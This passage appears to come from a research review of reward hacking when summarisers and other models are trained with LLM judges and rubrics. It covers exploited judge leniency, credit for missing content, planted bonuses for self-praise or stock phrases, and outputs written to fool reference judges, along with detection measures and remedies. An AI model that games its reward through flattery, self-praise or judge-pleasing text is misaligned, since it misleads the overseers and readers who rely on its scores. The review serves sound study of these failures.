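By contrast, Olev and Alumäe (2026) used no language-model judge in their reward. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, they trained speech models to write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The reward was the overlap between the medical concepts in the note and those in a reference note, which a program found by matching keywords and names. Another language model wrote the reference notes, and most of the consultations were synthetic.

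The models first learned to imitate the reference notes. Reinforcement learning then raised the smaller model's concept score on validation recordings from 0.496 to 0.547, and the resulting systems won both tracks of the competition they entered. The score includes precision, which discourages the obvious hack of listing every plausible diagnosis and drug, because each concept that isn't in the reference note lowers the score. This doesn't guarantee that the rest of the note is true.

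The competition's organisers checked this separately, using a Gemma 4 31B judge to split each note into claims and compare them with the consultation transcript, which the reward had never used. In the larger TalTech system's notes, 0.08% of claims were hallucinations, the lowest rate of any entry. The notes were of average length, at 295 words, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so there was no sign that the system was listing many guesses.

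This is better evidence than a repeat of the reward would be, since the judge and the reward used different methods and different source material. But the organisers judged only competition entries, so there is no hallucination rate for the same model before reinforcement learning, which may have raised or lowered it. Olev and Alumäe also report a system-level correlation of 0.91 between concept scores and judged faithfulness across 21 systems, but as with ratings of news summaries, agreement on single notes may be much weaker.

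### What people rated

The eight trials used human raters in very different ways.

| Trial | What people did | Main evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ranked trained and baseline summaries | Human preference |
| Song and colleagues | Checked facts in trained and untrained summaries | Human checks, same method by judge |
| Liu and colleagues | Chose the more complete of two trained summaries | Two automatic evaluators |
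| He and colleagues | Nothing | The judge used in training |
| Li and colleagues | Rated topics, looked for repetition | Text similarity, separate judge |
| Arora and colleagues | Rated synopses of themselves | Separate judge, users' behaviour |
| *SUMONE* | Nothing | Success on other tasks |
| Olev and Alumäe | Nothing | Concept overlap, separate judge |

Human raters helped evaluate summaries in five trials, but they rated summaries from both trained and untrained models in only two, both from 2024 or earlier. The other six trials offer various kinds of weaker evidence about quality. A higher score from the training judge shows that the policy can learn the reward. A higher score from a separate judge makes it less likely that the policy has merely learned one model's quirks, but two judges can overrate the same things. Success on another task shows that the summary contains useful information.

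None of the eight trials had people compare summaries from before and after reinforcement learning on detailed rubric scores. Lee and colleagues used human raters and a live judge, but no definition of quality. Song and colleagues used detailed criteria and human checks, but trained on fixed pairs, so the policy could not learn to exploit the judge's mistakes through trial and error. He and colleagues used rubric scores and a live judge, but no human raters.

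A basic version of the missing comparison would not need many human judgements. If people truly prefer the trained summariser's output 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 800. The two sets of summaries should have similar lengths, since length accounted for more than half of RLAIF's apparent lead.

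## Experiments on exploited judge errors

Researchers have distinguished real improvement from exploited judge errors by rescoring outputs with judges not used in training, or by adding a known error to the judge and checking whether the model learns to exploit it. These experiments covered medical and science questions, instruction following and mathematics, so any conclusion about summaries is an inference.

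### A weak and a strong judge compared

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge marked each criterion as met or not met. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores and the training judge's came from the judges.

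Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. When GPT-4o mini disagreed with the majority, it was usually too lenient. In science, it wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%.

To see whether training made these errors more common, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 300 test questions at checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is

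$$\frac{\text{total weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{total weight of new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the reference judges all reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

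Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In the medical run, the score from the reference judges rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. The HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 0.214 for the untrained model to a peak of 0.293 with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and then to 0.277 at the end. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316.

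Larger policies also exploited the judge's errors. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies scored higher with the reference judges.

The exploitation rate needs to be read alongside the reference score, because it can rise either when the policy collects more undeserved credit or when it stops earning deserved credit, which makes errors a larger share of the new credits. Some new credits may also be random changes of verdict.

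The reference judges make mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the reference judges did, with an F1 of about 80 out of 100, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o mini. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be errors by the reference judges. Each set-up was also run only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

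### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that all three reference judges rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining what the training judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. The criteria and summaries in the table are invented examples.

| Type of error | Share | Illustrative criterion | Summary that wrongly gets credit |
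|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Gives both the verdict and the sentence | Gives only the verdict |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | States that regulators must approve the merger | Says the companies expect the merger to close next year |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | States that unemployment fell to 4% | Says the article discusses unemployment |

In the most common subtype, about a third of all cases, the judge marked a two-part criterion as met when the answer met only one part, even though the grading prompt said to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part. Splitting such criteria in two would be a natural response, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

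GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer errors but still makes all three types.

The judge can make the same errors when it checks key facts. A key fact may name two or three people or places, and a summary can convey only part of it. Asking whether the fact "follows from" the summary also encourages the judge to infer something the summary never states.

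### Credit for missing content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) call the most extreme case "vacuous credit", where the judge gives a high score on a criterion although the required information or action is completely absent. In one of their medical examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

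To measure how much credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. One copy left out everything needed to meet the criterion, and the other left out only generic statements. They then counted how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | After deleting required content | After deleting generic statements |
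|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content lowered the credit for GPT-4o mini's responses by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Facts are hard to remove completely, so the edits may have left traces of the required content, which could make these figures somewhat too high. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, but 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

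One vacuous credit can make GRPO raise the probability of a summary that it would otherwise lower. Suppose four summaries have rewards of 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50, and the first reward includes 0.20 for a finding that the summary never mentions. The average is 0.55, so the first summary has a positive advantage and training makes it more probable. Without that credit, its reward would be 0.40 and the average would be 0.50, so training would make it less probable.

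The clinical notes are the closest evidence to summaries, because each condenses a consultation transcript. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and tested eight ways of prompting a judge to find errors. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it lower at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When the flawed note omitted a fact, the rate was only 0.50 to 0.63.

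An omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to check. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, but the two versions of this method still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. They also wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of sound notes. This supports using key-fact lists to check completeness, although Fan and Yoon found that a judge can also credit a named item that isn't there.

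*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a summary conveys a given fact without asking a judge for a verdict. A program replaces that fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much a language model's probability for the summary changes. The change should be larger if the summary conveys the fact than if it omits the fact.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

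Calculating the exploitation rate takes three strong reference judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. During training the policy sees the question but not the rubric. To measure the gap, they show it both, sample ten answers per question, and calculate how probable those answers would have been without the rubric:

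$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric. The gap is normally negative. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. The training reward did not show this, since it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

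Stopping at the right time recovered little in the medical runs with the weak judge. Checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best checkpoint on the reference score, while those chosen by training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The gap also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. When the reference models compared medical answers without the rubric, they mostly preferred the untrained model's answers, even to those of the policy trained with the strong judge.

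The measure may need changes for summaries. The medical and science rubrics often stated what a good answer should contain, and reading them raised even the untrained model's score from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. A fixed rubric that asks for a faithful, complete and concise summary contains much less of the answer. Showing the summariser the list of key facts would be a closer equivalent, but nobody has tested whether the gap would then work as a stopping signal.

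### Adding a known bias to the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy begins to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the output against the rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

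$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. "Clean" means only that the score lacks the added bonus, since the first judge has biases of its own. Two of the researchers rescored outputs from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following, using the VerInstruct dataset, and on health questions from HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs that contained the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

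| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health answers | Polite or reassuring ending | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health answers | Stock closing phrase | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health answers | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

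The odds ratio is the odds that a successful output contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, measured over the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds were about half as high for successful outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute the different starting times to the clean reward's effect on each feature. Learning the task suppresses a feature that occurs mostly in bad outputs. It doesn't suppress one that is equally common in good and bad outputs, so the policy soon finds the bonus for that feature.

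The pattern is clear within each task, but it rests on six runs and the ratios are imprecise. When measured over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio was 1.01 for the three-part structure and 0.78 for the stock closing phrase, although hacking began much later for the structure. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking with the closing phrase start at step 70 instead of step 133.

Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly. The three-part structure spread slowly whatever the size of the bonus, probably because it was hard for the model to write. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the three-part structure in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%.

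Hacking lowered scores on separate tests of the same skills. The instruction-following scores below come from a benchmark called IFBench.

| Training | Instruction following | Health answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words or phrases | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for three-part structure | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Bonus for polite ending | No hacking | 43.2 |
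| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both tasks. Its low odds ratios mean it was more common in bad outputs, which suggests the same cause as in the arithmetic trials by Egashira and colleagues. A developer who checked for hacking only in the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

A general benchmark can also fail to reveal this kind of exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained on instruction following with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, while the policy trained on the clean reward scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may also favour self-praise.

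No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings, which were polite endings in instruction following and the three-part structure in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely to learn from the bonus, but they did not test this by training for longer.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the clean score. It detected hacking in all six affected runs, and its estimates of the step where hacking began were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at most. They did not test the agent on the two runs without hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

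### Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

If a policy can exploit only what it already sometimes writes, developers might be able to predict the first exploited flaw before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on mathematics. Their judges compared an answer with the correct one, and some could be fooled by outputs with no mathematics in them, such as a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim to be right, or an opening phrase with nothing after it. They define a flaw's exposure as

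$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs with the flaw, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that training rewards the flaw.

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of the 14 flaws naturally in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each flaw to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. They rotated these shares among the flaws so that the common ones weren't always those that judges accepted most. They counted a flaw as exploited when wrong but accepted outputs with that flaw rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

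The policy exploited judge errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in 2. The policy never exploited a flaw with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded outputs per step.

The predictions also held in new runs. Six runs had only two planted flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit and the range of steps in which it would start. In four others, a program rejected one flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in three. Blocking the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another.

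A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted the planted flaws more often.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. GRPO helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight outputs in a group, each accepted output has an advantage of

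$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of outputs and 0.69 when it accepts 65%, so a successful trick earns much more where honest attempts usually fail. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference. For a summariser, the equivalent of a hard problem might be a long or technical document whose summaries rarely score well.

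Here is a hypothetical example for summaries, with 256 outputs per step and a judge that either passes or fails each one:

| Flaw | Share of summaries | Judge passes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing claim to have covered every key point | 0.5% | 90% | 1.15 |
| A vague sentence in place of a specific finding | 2% | 60% | 3.07 |
| An invented figure | 6% | 15% | 2.30 |

Training would at first reward the vague sentence most often, though it is neither the most common flaw nor the one the judge passes most often. Exposure alone overstates the danger of the invented figure. If the judge passes 20% of all summaries, those with an invented figure pass less often than average, so GRPO would discourage them. Lyu and colleagues found that a score that accounts for this effect was slightly better at predicting exploitation.

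The closing claim could still become a problem later. Exposure predicts only which flaw comes first. Once one flaw fills most of a group, a second flaw that the judge accepts more often can replace it, if the policy still produces the second flaw. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted flaws.

The figure of 1.92 comes from one small policy and shouldn't be used as a safety limit for summarisers. Many rubric judges give partial credit. For these, the average number of undeserved points would be a reasonable substitute for the acceptance rate, but that version of the measure is untested.

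### Plausible errors and reference judges that share them

A policy can exploit a judge without planted flaws if the judge already accepts many ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with judges that were given the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows three judges used to train the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters. The figures for wrong answers come from training, and those for accuracy come from separate test problems.

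| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After 100–150 steps | Policy's accuracy, before | At step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The larger judges were harder to exploit, but even the 7B judge came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers. The wrong answers it accepted looked plausible. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which was given as 31 instead of 41. For summarisers, this kind of error may be a greater risk than an output such as a lone punctuation mark, because a summary can similarly contain one wrong date among many correct details.

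Training the smaller model on the correct verdicts gave no detectable gain either, so its flat accuracy with the 7B judge doesn't show that the judge was at fault. The drop in its accuracy with the smaller judges is better evidence that those judges were at fault. For the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, correct verdicts raised accuracy by about 5 points, but no judge produced a detectable gain.

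Exploited errors can also be harder to notice when the judge is stronger. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its preferences. Policies easily exploited the judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge, but did so by learning to write outputs that fooled it and other judges. Gupta and Joshi report that such a policy won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a later version of Arena-Hard.

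An exploitation rate calculated with reference judges would miss errors of this kind, because the reference judges would approve the undeserved credit.

### Repeating the experiments on summaries

To repeat the first experiment, researchers would train copies of the same summariser on the same documents, some with a weak judge and some with a strong one, and score their summaries at regular checkpoints with judges from other developers. They should report the exploitation rate for each criterion, since an overall figure could hide the fact that a judge catches false statements but often misses omissions. Each set-up would need several runs. People would also have to check a few hundred new credits against the source, including some that every judge accepts.

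The CHERRL experiment would need few changes to work for summarisation. Adding a bonus for a stock closing phrase to the scores from a judge of faithfulness and completeness would show when a summariser starts using the phrase and how much summary quality is lost as a result. A bonus for vague wording might be more informative, because vague sentences contain fewer checkable errors and may already score well for faithfulness.

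To measure exposure before training, researchers would sample about 4,000 summaries from the starting policy, as Lyu and colleagues did with answers, and count how often each suspected flaw occurs. If a flaw never appears in 4,000 samples, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%. At 256 summaries per training step, that is fewer than one flawed summary every five steps on average.

Researchers would then plant each flaw in sound summaries and record how often the judge still gives full marks. Vasava and Jiang have released code for making pairs of clean and corrupted summaries, but the acceptance rate must include the pairs in which the judge's rating doesn't change. The equivalent for the completeness criterion is Fan and Yoon's deletion test, with a separate check that the deleted fact is really gone from the summary.

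Judge errors could be easier or harder to exploit in summarisation than in the medical experiments. A summary judge is given the source, so it can check statements that a medical judge must assess from its training. But many summary rubrics use the same criteria for every document, unlike the medical rubrics, which changed with every question, so a phrase that wrongly raises the score on one article may do so on all of them.

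## Experiments on incomplete rubrics

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse texts if the rubric leaves out part of what makes a text good. For example, if a rubric for summaries covers only completeness, a summary loses no points for being twice as long as it should be. Using a more accurate judge doesn't solve this problem, and measures that compare judges on the same rubric, such as the exploitation rate, can't detect it.

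### The same judges with and without the rubric

To look for this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy they had trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared it with the untrained model on 500 questions. The three reference judges from the exploitation experiments preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had each question's rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

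In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated every answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Training with either judge lowered overall quality, but the drop with the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, was more than twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science.

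The judges without the rubric are also language models, and they were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares two sets of instructions, and part of the reversal may come from the second set's emphasis on accuracy. The factual correctness scale also uses the number of errors, so that an answer with five or more false claims gets a 1 and an answer with one or two minor ones gets a 5. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same proportion of false claims.

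### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the criteria ask for. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into two main classes. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria penalise errors or unwanted content, for example by requiring that an answer make no incorrect medical statements. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The researchers argue that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can't foresee every way it might mislead or ramble.

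The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%; advice to consult a doctor is easy to add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

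Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question at eight checkpoints, to separate the effect of training from differences between questions. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy apparently produced more claims at about the same error rate, so the number of errors grew with length.

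This evidence is correlational. Long answers, false claims and presence-based credit increased together, but that does not show that the balance of the rubric caused the increase. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and its conciseness by 1.38. This is consistent with the rubric's balance being the cause, but the questions were different and the policy had not trained on those rubrics. A direct test would train several policies on the same questions with different weights for absence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues leave this test to future work.

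### Changing only the reward

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test by training copies of the same model with GRPO and changing only the reward. One reward measured how many of a question's key points the answer covered. Another was 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise, and a third averaged the two. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on FACTS Grounding. Answers in this benchmark must rely on a supplied document, so the task is fairly close to summarisation. Each figure is the average from two judges.

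| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Average of both | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |

Rewarding coverage alone tripled the number of factual sentences and cut the share of fully supported answers by almost half. Rewarding support alone led the model to write less. In early runs with a second model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Training on the average of the two rewards improved both coverage and support over the untrained model.

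Greater length alone could explain the fall from 44% to 25%, as the medical correlations also suggest. If each sentence is supported with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ sentences is fully supported with probability $p^n$. The untrained model's figures then imply that $p$ is about 92%, and the coverage-only model's figures imply about 95%, so individual sentences need not have become less reliable. This is only a rough calculation, because errors in real answers aren't independent. The training and the evaluation used the same grading prompt, so ratings by people would be a useful check.

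*MaxIM* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries. It trains a model to build up a summary incrementally, with separate reward terms for how informative the summary is and how consistent it stays. Dropping the consistency term raised the rate of contradictions on chatbot conversations from 4.27% to 6.48%. A version without the reward for task success had a rate of 10.53%, so the consistency term was not the only one that reduced contradictions.

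### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can also leave out the fact that an answer gets wrong. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors in medical answers written by OpenAI's o3. A second model added one error to each copy of an answer, chosen from 13 kinds, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and flawed answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. A judge then scored the original and flawed answers with each benchmark's rubrics.

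| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Flawed answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion mentioned the altered fact. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the flawed one in 60.5% of pairs with a wrong treatment, but in only 19.9% of those with a wrong dose. In pairs with invented evidence, the original scored higher 18.8% of the time and the flawed answer 15.6%. HealthBench Professional produced many ties, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

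Some ties may have occurred because the judge missed an error that a criterion did cover. But when Farrow and colleagues had two other judges regrade a set of HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result. The study trained no policy, but because so many pairs tied, a policy trained on these rubrics would often get no extra reward for avoiding such errors.

The researchers also tried two partial fixes. When they added a criterion for each kind of error, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended. They also used web searches to check individual claims in 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. The searches found about 78% of the planted errors, but they also led to at least one claim being flagged in 55.3% of the original answers.

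Checking every sentence of a summary for faithfulness can catch false statements that nobody anticipated, which a list of key facts can't do. A summary of a drug trial could convey every fact on the list, add a death that never happened, and still score 100% for completeness.

### A run in which responses became shorter

Training on rubric scores doesn't always produce longer texts. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and an average of 7.4 pass-or-fail criteria per prompt. By step 25, the average score on 81 validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average response length had fallen 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

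The gain in quality is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch picked step 25 because it scored highest of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4 mini scored fresh responses from the untrained model and the step-25 checkpoint, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. The responses also grew long again, averaging 1,452 tokens in the last of five passes through the training data, more than in the first. The validation score had fallen to 0.629 by step 45.

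The run still shows that a rubric reward doesn't have to favour length, since the best-scoring checkpoint wrote shorter responses than the untrained model. The task may explain the difference from the medical run, because the largest gains in this run were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, which a response can't usually meet by adding facts.

### A long and a short summary

For summaries, a checklist of key facts is a purely presence-based rubric. The medical results suggest that a summariser trained on it alone would write longer and longer summaries, and the highest possible reward would go to a copy of the source. An invented example shows how other terms change this. The source has 1,000 words and ten key facts, and every sentence has 20 words. The first reward is completeness alone, and the second is the average of completeness and faithfulness. The third subtracts a length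 cost from that average:

$$R = \frac{\text{faithfulness} + \text{completeness}}{2} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{words in the summary}}{\text{words in the source}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5.

| Summary | Key facts conveyed | False sentences | Checklist only | With faithfulness | With length cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 1,000 words | 10 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Long, 400 words | 9 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.725 |
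| Short, 100 words | 7 | 0 of 5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Adding faithfulness narrows the long summary's lead over the short one from 0.20 to 0.075 but doesn't reverse it. One false sentence in 20 lowers faithfulness by only 5 percentage points, and the summariser could reduce the effect of the error further by adding true but unimportant sentences. A stricter check that sets faithfulness to zero if any sentence is false would cut the long summary's reward to 0.45, below the short one's 0.85. The copy would still get 1.00, since only the length penalty lowers its reward.

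Here the weight $\lambda$ must exceed 0.25 for the short summary to receive a higher reward than the long one, but it can also be too large. Each extra key fact adds 0.05 to the reward, while a 20-word sentence subtracts $0.02\lambda$. If each fact needs its own 20-word sentence, a summariser would increase its reward by leaving key facts out once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5.

Training has gone wrong both when the length penalty was too weak and when it was the only training signal. *SUMONE* uses a length penalty of the same form, divided by the maximum allowed length. Of the four weights tested, 0.1 worked best, while 0.01 led to needlessly long summaries. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tests a summariser of a model's reasoning trained on a length penalty alone. Its median summary length fell to 139 tokens, and accuracy fell by 11.2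 points.

Selecting FeedSum training pairs by completeness alone lowered faithfulness and conciseness only slightly, so the checklist may be less dangerous in practice than the example implies. However, because those pairs were fixed, the policy had little chance to learn that copying raises its score.

A program should measure length, because a judge may not notice when a text is too long. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 2 of 14 overlong replies and rated 11 of the other 12 "just right".

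## Reported failures and trials of remedies

Reward hacking also occurs in ordinary training runs, where nobody has deliberately introduced a flaw or bias. In the cases developers have reported, the policy typically starts producing text suited to the judge rather than the reader.

### Failures that developers noticed

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes a policy that learned to open with compliments to the user and to praise its own answers. The developers found this by examining outputs with suspiciously high rewards from early runs. They then added a rubric that penalised this behaviour to later stages of training.

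*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports a similar problem in training models to follow detailed instructions. The policy added evaluations of its own work, apparently to persuade the judge that it had met every requirement. In response, the developers added a fixed set of criteria that penalise known failures. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, note a drawback of this remedy, which is that somebody has to write the criteria. The technical report on *Kimi K2* (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a rubric reward with two rules of the same kind. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the response is good.

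A system can exploit a judge even when no model is being trained. Wahi used an automatic optimiser to rewrite the prompt of a model that reviewed contracts, while a judge checked the model's written rationales. The optimiser made the model wrap every rationale in stock phrases full of vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects. Exposing this required a measure separate from the judge, because the same vocabulary would also have raised the judge's pass rate on new contracts.

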